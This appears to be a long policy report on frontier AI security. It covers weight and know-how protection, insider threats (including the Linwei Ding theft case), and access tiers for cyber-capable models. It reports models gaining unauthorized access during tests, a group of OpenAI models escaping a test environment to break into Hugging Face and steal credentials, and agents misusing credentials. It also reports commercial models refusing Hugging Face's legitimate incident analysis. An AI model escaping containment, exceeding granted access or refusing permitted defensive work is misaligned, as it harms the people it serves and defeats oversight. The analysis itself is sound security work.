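A limit on outgoing data protects weights far better than it protects know-how. At ten kilobytes per second, sending out one terabyte of weights takes 3.2 years, while a training technique that fits into one kilobyte of text takes a tenth of a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's five categories of attacker to such techniques, with the help of 20 experts, and identified 44 attack vectors. Six of them are new, mainly because people can pass on a technique by talking about it. The SL2 rule that keeps weights off laptops removes a whole class of risks, but there is no practical equivalent for techniques, which researchers keep in code, documents, messages and their own memories.

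The most valuable techniques can be hard to guard. The experts gave the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, part of the design behind today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest attacker, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes work mainly because the defender makes a mistake. Even at a company with excellent technical controls, how careful each person is therefore matters more for protecting know-how than for protecting weights.

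The division of knowledge that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend becomes stricter at each level:

- At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it.
- At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments, each with its own list of authorized people.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments.
- At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive ones, and staff might even live on site.

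This separation hinders research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The researchers warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may undo the separation by revealing one team's secrets to another.

A company may reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its techniques. But a technique can improve several generations of models, so the effects of losing it may last longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which techniques are worth the effort of protecting.

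### What stronger security cost Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes concretely what adopting such measures involves. In early April 2026, the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its security. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the older controls could not handle.

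Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless it has been permitted. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity and retired some old infrastructure.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The main burdens Anthropic described were a few months of skilled people's time and delayed products. It did not say how many accounts lost access or which RAND level it had reached, so its description can't be used to estimate the resources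 needed to reach SL3.

Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The company said its internal security had not contributed to these incidents, but admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in such tests, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. RAND insists on independent layers to guard against this kind of mistake, although it was writing about the theft of weights.

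### Do high levels slow research too much?

The most common objection to SL4 and SL5 is that a company at these levels would fall behind its competitors. RAND expected SL4 to require far more compromises on productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and the SL5 draft would require even more. Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may be unable to train a model across several sites if they have to move large amounts of data on physical media.

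They reply, in part, that only a small section of the company has to work under the strictest rules. Researchers can still test ideas quickly on the wider SL5 network, outside the enclaves, and AI agents can run experiments there in confined environments. The draft is also meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access. If they are right, cutting those models off from the internet would cost it less than it would cost a company today.

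The other part of the reply is that companies should prepare for SL5 now, even if they don't adopt it yet. Nevo makes the same argument about the US government's role, and adds that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. This is a good answer to people who oppose any preparation, because secure buildings and chips take years to develop and a company cannot order them in an emergency. It is a weaker answer to people who worry about the effects of adopting the measures, since that is when the delays would begin.

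It also leaves open whether any company would switch them on. Nevo says a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow. It would also bear only a fraction of the harm if its models were compromised. Such a company could prepare for SL5 for years and then keep finding reasons to wait. This is an argument for a rule that binds all the leading companies, because each could then accept the delay without falling behind the others.

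### Where the leading developers stand

The public knows little about which level any developer has reached. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies that no frontier company is at SL5 now. Many of the experts who spoke to RAND in 2024 believed that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially those at the lower levels.

Company commitments give some further clues, but they go out of date quickly. Nevo, using documents from 2025, wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo found no commitment from OpenAI to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have done more than it promised, and both may have changed their plans since.

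The level names can also mislead. The "AI Safety Level 3" protections that Anthropic activated in 2025 belong to the company's own scale, and the shared number does not mean that it has reached RAND's SL3. Leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against insiders working with foreign intelligence services, which suggests that they have not reached SL4, the level that should stop most such operations.

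## Insiders: whose access a company must limit

An insider is someone whose work gives them access to the holder's systems. Insider risk is the risk that an insider uses that access to cause harm, or lets somebody else use it. Careless or frightened employees can also pose this risk, and controls that stop dishonest employees may not stop them.

### Careless, coerced and disloyal insiders

A careless insider means no harm, but gives an outsider access by clicking on a phishing link, leaving a password in a shared file or approving a request without reading it. A coerced insider knowingly does wrong because someone is blackmailing them or threatening their family. A disloyal insider does so willingly, perhaps for money, out of resentment or to please a future employer.

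A phishing-resistant login key protects an engineer who might type a password into a fake page, but it doesn't stop one who plans to sell the model's weights, because that engineer has a genuine key. A background check may reveal the seller's debts but not a colleague's inattentiveness. Someone acting under threat is hard to catch with either method, since they log in with their own key and may have had a clean record until the threats began.

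An attacker who learns that an employee carelessly broke a minor rule can threaten to report the employee unless they break a more serious one. A company that fires people for small lapses makes this blackmail easier, which is one reason to let staff report their own mistakes without penalty.

### What each control can stop

Vetting mainly guards against disloyalty, though it can also identify people who would be easy to coerce. It does little to prevent carelessness. Its main weakness is that people change after the check. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, had worked on anthrax for years with official approval. A company that relies on vetting therefore has to repeat it.

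Dividing work on a need-to-know basis applies the principle of least privilege to information. It limits what any insider can give away, whatever their reason, though it doesn't make anyone more careful or loyal. It also can't keep a secret from the people whose work requires it, and those are the people an attacker would most like to recruit.

Granting access for one task and a limited time mostly protects against carelessness. An engineer who needs the weights for four hours a month would have access about 0.5% of the time, so someone who hijacks the account at a random moment probably couldn't open them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists a related rule that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. But a disloyal engineer can wait for a legitimate task, and a blackmailer can tell a victim to do the same.

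Multi-party authorization is the main defence against a disloyal insider who acts alone. It may also protect staff from coercion, because there is less point in threatening an engineer who can't deliver the weights without a colleague's approval. The rule deters threats only if the people who might make them know about it, so the company has a reason to publicize it.

Logging who did what can deter a disloyal insider who expects to be caught, but an insider under threat may fear the blackmailer more than the employer. Logs can also help a company stop a slow theft if someone reviews them in time. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that the company noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

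Removing employees' access when they leave stops them from using it afterward, and it closes forgotten accounts that an attacker could take over. But a disloyal employee can copy files before telling the company they are resigning, so the company should also review a leaver's recent activity.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China.

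Ding took trade secrets, not model weights. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The first indictment put the number of files at more than 500, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised it to more than 1,000.

Google discovered these uploads around 29 December 2023, more than 19 months after they began and almost eight months after they ended. Google had controls in place at the time, and the table compares those described in the 2024 indictment with what happened.

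| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose duties related to the secrets could open them | Ding's duties did |
| Software monitored certain data transfers | He pasted the text into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those |
| Google compared badge scans with the location of network logins | A colleague scanned his badge while he was in China |
| Google logged file transfers | Investigators found the uploads in the records only in late December 2023 |
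| After detecting new uploads that month, Google had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything | He signed on 8 December and did not mention the earlier files |
| Google could lock his laptop remotely | It did so around 29 December, three days after he resigned |

Google searched the employee's history after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It could have run the same search on 8 December, when it already knew that he had broken its rules by uploading files to a personal account. Instead, it relied on his written assurance for three more weeks.

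The badge scans are also a warning about two-person rules, because an approver who would do a colleague a favor without asking why gives little protection against a disloyal colleague. The person who did the scanning was an intern, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and may not have known what the scans were for.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state. Chhabria found too little evidence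 that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing and that the US State Department had sanctioned his business network.

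At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". But his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a feeble theft went unnoticed for 19 months, a foreign intelligence service could presumably have carried out a more effective one.

The case is weaker evidence about weights, which are much larger files, and Google might well have noticed somebody copying them. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about six megabytes. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes per hour makes stealing a large model impractical, but somebody could still copy out that much text in 15 hours.

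### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) classified insiders by their access, not their skill. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. All other insiders were basic. An engineer with such access therefore counted as sophisticated even if they knew nothing about hacking.

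Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company's standard for protecting the weights of its more dangerous models, must guard against. According to Anthropic's changelog, where the company describes the change as a minor revision, the previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The narrower standard took effect on 14 May 2025, and later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it.

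The exclusion also means that when Anthropic gives an employee access to these systems, the standard no longer requires the company to protect the weights from that employee. Anthropic could give access to another 100 people, which would make the weights less safe, and the standard would be no harder to meet.

It was also unclear whether the term "insiders" covered people who work for other companies. Anthropic's models run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those companies' staff can reach the hardware. In an online debate about version 2.2, a critic and a defender of Anthropic disagreed about whether these staff were insiders.

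The critic argued that an insider is an employee, or at most a contractor, of Anthropic itself, because the policy referred to "internal employees" and dealt with vendors separately. On this reading, cloud staff were outsiders, and the standard had to protect against them. The critic thought that someone with unlimited access to a server and the backing of their own executives could probably extract the weights, which would mean Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

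Anthropic could avoid that conclusion by counting cloud staff as sophisticated insiders, but then the standard would exclude far more people. The critic estimated 2,000 to 3,000, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. At a hypothetical rate of one serious lapse per thousand people per year, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be 86% to 95% for the larger group and 5% to 10% for the smaller. The comparison is rough because a cloud technician's lapse would often expose less than an authorized engineer's.

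The defender first replied that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition, because thousands of cloud staff did not have authorized access to the weights. The critic pointed out that the policy referred to access to systems and did not mention authorization. The defender then said they had taken the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the policy was worded differently. On that reading, the standard did have to stop a technician who could touch the machines but had no permission to open the weights, and the defender had the impression that it would.

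| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | What the standard requires for a cloud technician with no permission to open the weights |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | Protection, because the technician is an outsider |
| Anyone with permission to open the weights | Protection, because the technician has no permission |
| Anyone who can reach the machines | Nothing, because the standard excludes the technician |

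By the end, both sides thought that the standard had to protect against such a technician, but they still disagreed about whether it did. Another participant argued that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's own staff no way to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with physical access to a machine have a long history of defeating such protections. The gap that Thiergart and colleagues found in protection against physical attacks partly supports the critic, but it doesn't show that a technician could easily steal the weights.

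A company can better judge whom to guard against by what people are able to reach than by what they are permitted to do, because permissions reflect the company's intentions, which a thief will ignore.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect in February but doesn't settle the question. It drops the fixed lists of required controls, which the company had found too rigid. Anthropic's February risk report still defines sophisticated insiders as those with access to "systems that process model weights", and still leaves them out of scope. Anthropic admits there that stopping them would take security investments beyond what it has achieved. The report also lists physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the dangers the company's security program considers. This fits the defender's reading, although the definition doesn't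 mention cloud staff.

The August risk report changed the appendix on weight security again. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes this change and many others in the report mainly to concern about offensive hacking. The report also disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors can therefore have as much access as some employees, as the one who reached Claude Mythos Preview did, and a list of insiders based on the payroll would miss them.

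Access lists must cover automated accounts, because AI agents now hold credentials too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 very occasionally used credentials in ways the user had not intended, and the August report disclosed a case, noted by Zvi, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

### What the controls cost

To catch insiders who misuse their access, a company also has to watch employees who have done nothing wrong. In February, Anthropic described an AI system that monitors staff coding sessions with its Claude models. For more than 90% of employees, it checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands for misbehavior by the model. The records also include the employees' own work, so the company could search them for misbehavior by employees. A small minority of staff opted out, some because they handle user data that needs stronger privacy protection.

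The supervisor flags around 10,000 items a week. Other software filters and summarizes them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Having a person read so few transcripts in full intrudes less on privacy, but it makes detection depend heavily on the filter, which Anthropic did not include in its test of the supervisor.

**Exclusion by nationality.** A company may want to keep foreign employees away from its most sensitive work, as a US export order on Anthropic's models required in June 2026. A bar on everyone without US citizenship would have excluded Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence, but it would also exclude many loyal people and miss disloyal citizens.

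Shortening the access list can reduce the risk of a serious lapse far more than barring foreign nationals, even if foreign nationals are assumed to be more likely to have one. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff are foreign nationals and, purely for the sake of argument, that two in a thousand of them have a serious lapse each year, compared with one in a thousand of their colleagues. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is then 73%. Barring all 300 lowers it to 50%, while cutting the list to 50 people with the same mix of nationalities lowers it to 6%.

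Insiders can also be suspected of more than the evidence supports. Prosecutors brought 21 charges against Haoyang Yu, a US citizen born in China, over chip designs that belonged to his former employer, and won a conviction on one. The judge refused to dismiss the case for bias but acknowledged it was hard to say Yu's race or ethnicity had played no part, according to The Lexington Observer's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023). The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin under the government's China Initiative, which ended in 2022. A company that treats ancestry as a warning sign risks repeating this and may drive away people it needs.

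**Access limits slow work.** Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices, so a researcher who wants to try a new tool may have to wait. If 100 people each make two requests a week and wait half an hour for each, the company loses up to 100 working hours a week, though some of them will do other work while they wait. Long waits also tempt committed staff to get around the rule, which is the problem Norman described.

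Monitoring and need-to-know rules can discourage dissent within a company. An employee who knows that software monitors their sessions may decide not to write down a worry about the company's conduct. Need-to-know rules also leave fewer people able to notice that something is wrong, because someone who sees only one part of a project can't tell whether managers are misleading the public about the whole. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the objections people keep to themselves. A company can limit the damage by monitoring the systems that hold the model weights much more closely than ordinary messages, and by giving staff a reporting channel that the security team can't read.

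## Access tiers: the same model with different permissions

An access tier is a set of permissions a company gives to users who pass a stated check. Tiers limit what customers can do with a model, as insider controls do for the company's own staff. Customers have no access to the weights, but they could still ask the model for a working exploit.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) described the idea before companies used it on this scale. Under structured access, a developer offers a model through an interface that the developer controls, and prevents users from altering or copying the model to escape the limits. Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a model doesn't achieve the same result. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people couldn't use it at all, while those who found substitute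 code online could use all of it. With a hosted model, the developer can allow one use and block another, and can later withdraw a permission that turns out to be dangerous.

### What can differ between tiers

Companies need tiers because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. A company with one setting for everyone has to help both or block both. To treat them differently, it needs to know something about the user as well as the request.

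The simplest way for a company to create tiers is to loosen the safeguard classifiers for some users while everyone shares the same weights. A company can also offer a different model, trained to refuse less. It can vary the tools, for instance by letting some users give the model open-ended instructions while others receive only finished results. It may keep more records of what the more trusted users do and accept only organisations for the most permissive tier.

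Permissions can also vary by subject rather than following a single series of levels. When Anthropic announced a program for biologists in June 2026, it planned to remove the model's biology and chemistry safeguards for participants but keep the cybersecurity ones.

### How OpenAI admits people to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. It now runs the program as Daybreak, which has two tiers above standard access, Blue and Red.

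An individual can apply only for Blue. Before starting the identity check, the applicant needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy off it. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government ID. OpenAI then reviews the application and may refuse it. Users who later remove their only key can lose access, and have to repeat the identity check to apply again.

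An organisation's administrator submits its application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned defensive work. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

After approval, the organisation's administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, each user then has to switch it on. The table shows what the tiers permitted in late November 2026.

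| Tier | Who can have it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user of the model | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, plus the specialized model GPT-5.6 Cyber |
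| Red with separate approval | Red organisations approved for this model | GPT-6 Cyber, after OpenAI has verified the required security setup |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how an earlier set of tiers differed. In its example, a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The standard version refuses, but the trusted version writes it. The user then asks to try the exploit on a live web address. The trusted version refuses, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber builds a tool to do it. The example request includes no proof that the user owns the address, so the most permissive tier relies on the user's honesty about that.

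The gap between Blue and Red was very large when OpenAI introduced them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the external filters, but the model had also been trained to refuse such requests. The test left out routine defensive work such as checking a patch, where Blue may still help. But a professional tester with only Blue access would have got almost no help with the hardest part of the job.

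### Project Glasswing and one model under two names

Anthropic initially gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a program for repairing important software before attackers got similar models. The first participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

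Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, based in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, as well as companies and non-profits that maintain code used by many others. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security requirements but declined to name the organisations.

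A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. It was available to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable's classifiers sent requests to an older model if they were about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or if they appeared to be attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

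Because the weights are identical, the public version is less dangerous only as long as its classifiers work. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to get around them. Outside researchers tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

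Anthropic has since opened Mythos to many more people. In October it added the model to its Cyber Verification Program, whose lowest tier accepts individuals on ordinary paid plans. Anthropic aims to answer those applications within two days. An independent researcher can now apply for a kind of access that only about 50 organisations had in April, but the lowest tier doesn't cover developing exploits. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews the applications with the US government.

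### Stolen accounts and careless colleagues

Someone who steals a verified user's account also gets that user's permissions. A physical security key makes this harder, because a thief who learns the password still needs the key. But it doesn't help if the thief controls a laptop where the user is already logged in.

Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Contractors used this method to reach Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026. Anthropic requires customers in its lowest verification tier to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. Someone could do serious harm in that time with a model that can work around the clock. Anthropic plans to stop accepting API keys in this tier on 15 December 2026, and already requires customers on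 its own developer platform to turn them off in the higher tiers. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key is much less useful elsewhere.

None of these measures stops every theft, so the company also has to notice when an account starts behaving differently. According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

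An honest head of a security team might also pass every check and then give access to careless colleagues who don't need it. On Anthropic's Team plans, the customer can't limit access to a few users, so every user has it. Larger customers can assign access by role or workspace, but they depend on their administrator to do so carefully. In the higher tiers, only members of the testing team named in the application may have access. At an invented rate of one serious lapse per thousand people per year, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 7% for a team of 75 and 2.5% for a team of 25.

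A careful user can also cause harm by giving an agent too much freedom. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use a mode that checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI didn't require the mode, so the protection relies on the customer's care.

### A small hospital that can't pass the check

A hospital with two IT staff that wants to check whether an attacker could get into its computers could probably qualify for Anthropic's lowest tier. That tier requires proof that the organisation exists, a description of its security work and some basic account protections.

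The hospital would have much more trouble with the tier for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic asks for evidence such as a recognized security certificate, or a program at least a year old that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The hospital would also have to name its testing team and show that it has relevant experience. Two general technicians can't meet these conditions, even if they are honest.

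The conditions exist because a poorly protected hospital is an easy place to steal an account with access to a powerful model. Anthropic says an organisation that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply. The firm can then use the model and give the hospital only the finished work. OpenAI likewise lets approved partners build its cybersecurity models into products and services.

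Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, while somebody who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, Mythos scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't tell it to write an exploit.

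When customers receive only finished results, safety depends less on their care than it does with vetting, because even a malicious customer gets only what the product provides. The hospital, however, then depends on a supplier that may be expensive or busy when an attack begins, and it still needs someone to install the patches. Models now find so many flaws that Anthropic considers checking and repairing them the main bottleneck in cybersecurity.

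### Customers who want no data retained

Banks, law firms and hospitals often want an AI company to delete their requests immediately, an arrangement called zero data retention. This conflicts with monitoring, because an attacker can divide a job into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. A company that deletes each request after checking it can't link the requests to one another.

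From June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all use of its Mythos-class models, including Fable. Before that, customers with zero data retention could not get reduced cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic's application form *Cyber Use Case* stated. Many customers in regulated industries found retention difficult to accept, so both companies developed ways to monitor data without holding it themselves.

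In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for signs of misuse over time and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, except that OpenAI also receives the type and severity of each warning and can act on it. OpenAI's staff don't see the requests.

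Both designs should work well against a stolen account, because the customer wants to know about the theft. They are weaker against a customer who is misusing the model. Warnings that go only to that customer's staff may reach the people responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's staff would learn the type and severity of the activity, but they could not check whether the warning was right unless the customer shared the requests. A model company that wants to keep its most permissive tier safe therefore has a reason to require access to the data in that tier, even if it gives up that access elsewhere.

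### What the safeguards cost Hugging Face

The best-documented harm to a defender occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent had broken into its systems and stolen credentials over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agent had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards rejected it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none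 of the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped a test environment, where OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the usual classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). They were therefore less restricted than the models available to the company trying to investigate the attack.

OpenAI's trusted access program, which had existed since February, already offered vetted defenders looser safeguards for work such as malware analysis, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the incident. The security executive Diana Kelley says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered responders a verified way past the safeguards, which is a little too strong given OpenAI's program. Still, a program that takes days to review applications doesn't help a company that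 first applies during an attack. Defenders have to apply in advance, and many won't think to do so until they need access.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines. This advice is sensible for a technology company with suitable hardware, but few small hospitals could follow it.

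Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many other defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests, even for vetted users. In November some researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

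Average figures can understate how much these restrictions affect people who work in security or biology. Fable 5 switched to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of its users don't work in those fields. Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because it still passed requests on subjects such as virology to another model.

### What an identity check can show

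A passport and a professional certificate show an applicant's identity and skills, but not what they intend to do. Linwei Ding could easily have proved that he was a Google engineer, and a skilled attacker may hold the same certificates as a skilled defender.

Identity checks are still useful. Someone who has given their real name has more to fear from the police and can't easily return under another name after a ban. The checks also make it expensive to create hundreds of accounts and split an attack among them.

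A stricter check can turn away many honest people for each attacker it stops. If 10,000 people apply and ten are malicious, a check that catches nine of the ten but also rejects a tenth of the honest applicants would turn away 999 honest people. One attacker would still get in. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is likely wherever attackers are rare among applicants. OpenAI already counts thousands of security professionals in Daybreak, so it can't assume they are all honest.

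Monitoring has to catch attackers who gain access, but intent is hard to judge here too. The logs may show a user breaking into a server, but a hired tester does the same thing with the owner's consent. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this again relies on the customer's word. Monitoring works better on behavior that doesn't fit the stated job, such as a hospital's account attacking a bank.

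Access tiers reduce the need for individual care much less for approved users than for the public. The company blocks a public user's request for an exploit whatever the user's intentions. When it gives the exploit to an approved tester, it relies on the tester's honesty and on its own ability to notice misuse in time to prevent damage.

### Who gets to choose the defenders

The case for tiers is that the alternatives are worse for most people. If Anthropic released Mythos without safeguards, attackers would get it on the same day as defenders, and if it kept the model to itself, nobody else could use it to repair software. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Repairs had to begin early because the company expected in June that other developers would have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

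But tiers also let a private company decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access may find flaws that its competitors can't, and the AI company earns money from the customers it admits. OpenAI says buying its services doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, but it considers how well an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours large, well-known organisations over a small one that only wants to protect itself.

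The list of approved organisations can also matter outside the program. When the US government partly lifted its suspension of Anthropic's models in June, about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while the public still could not use Fable 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint about private power and gave two replies. First, publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. A hospital, for example, can't decide what attackers may do with open weights. Second, structured access doesn't require the developer to make the decisions. A government could set the standards, or an independent body could decide who gets which capabilities.

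The first reply is a good argument against unrestricted release, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to the company. Anyone who gives the second concedes that somebody else might choose better. So far the companies have kept most of the decisions. Anthropic withdraws access for policy violations at its sole discretion. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Blue users and ask them to apply again. A right to reasons and to an appeal outside the company would help people in that position without requiring the company to loosen any safeguard.

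## Contractors, testers and hosts: restrictions passed on by contract

AI companies also give access to people who are neither employees nor ordinary customers. Contractors talk to models and rate the answers, testers look for dangerous abilities before a release, and hosts run models on machines the company doesn't own. Some of them can use models the public can't, often with the safeguards off. The company can't supervise them as it does its own staff, so it passes its restrictions on by contract.

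### What a contract can require

The table lists the terms that matter most for access to a model.

| Term | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Limits what the outsider may do with the model | The outsider's staff ignore the limit or never hear of it |
| Named users | Allows access only to people on a list | Colleagues share a login, or nobody updates the list |
| Security terms | Require measures such as isolated networks and physical login keys | Someone configures them wrongly |
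| Audit rights | Let the holder inspect the outsider's systems and records | The holder never inspects, or there are no records |
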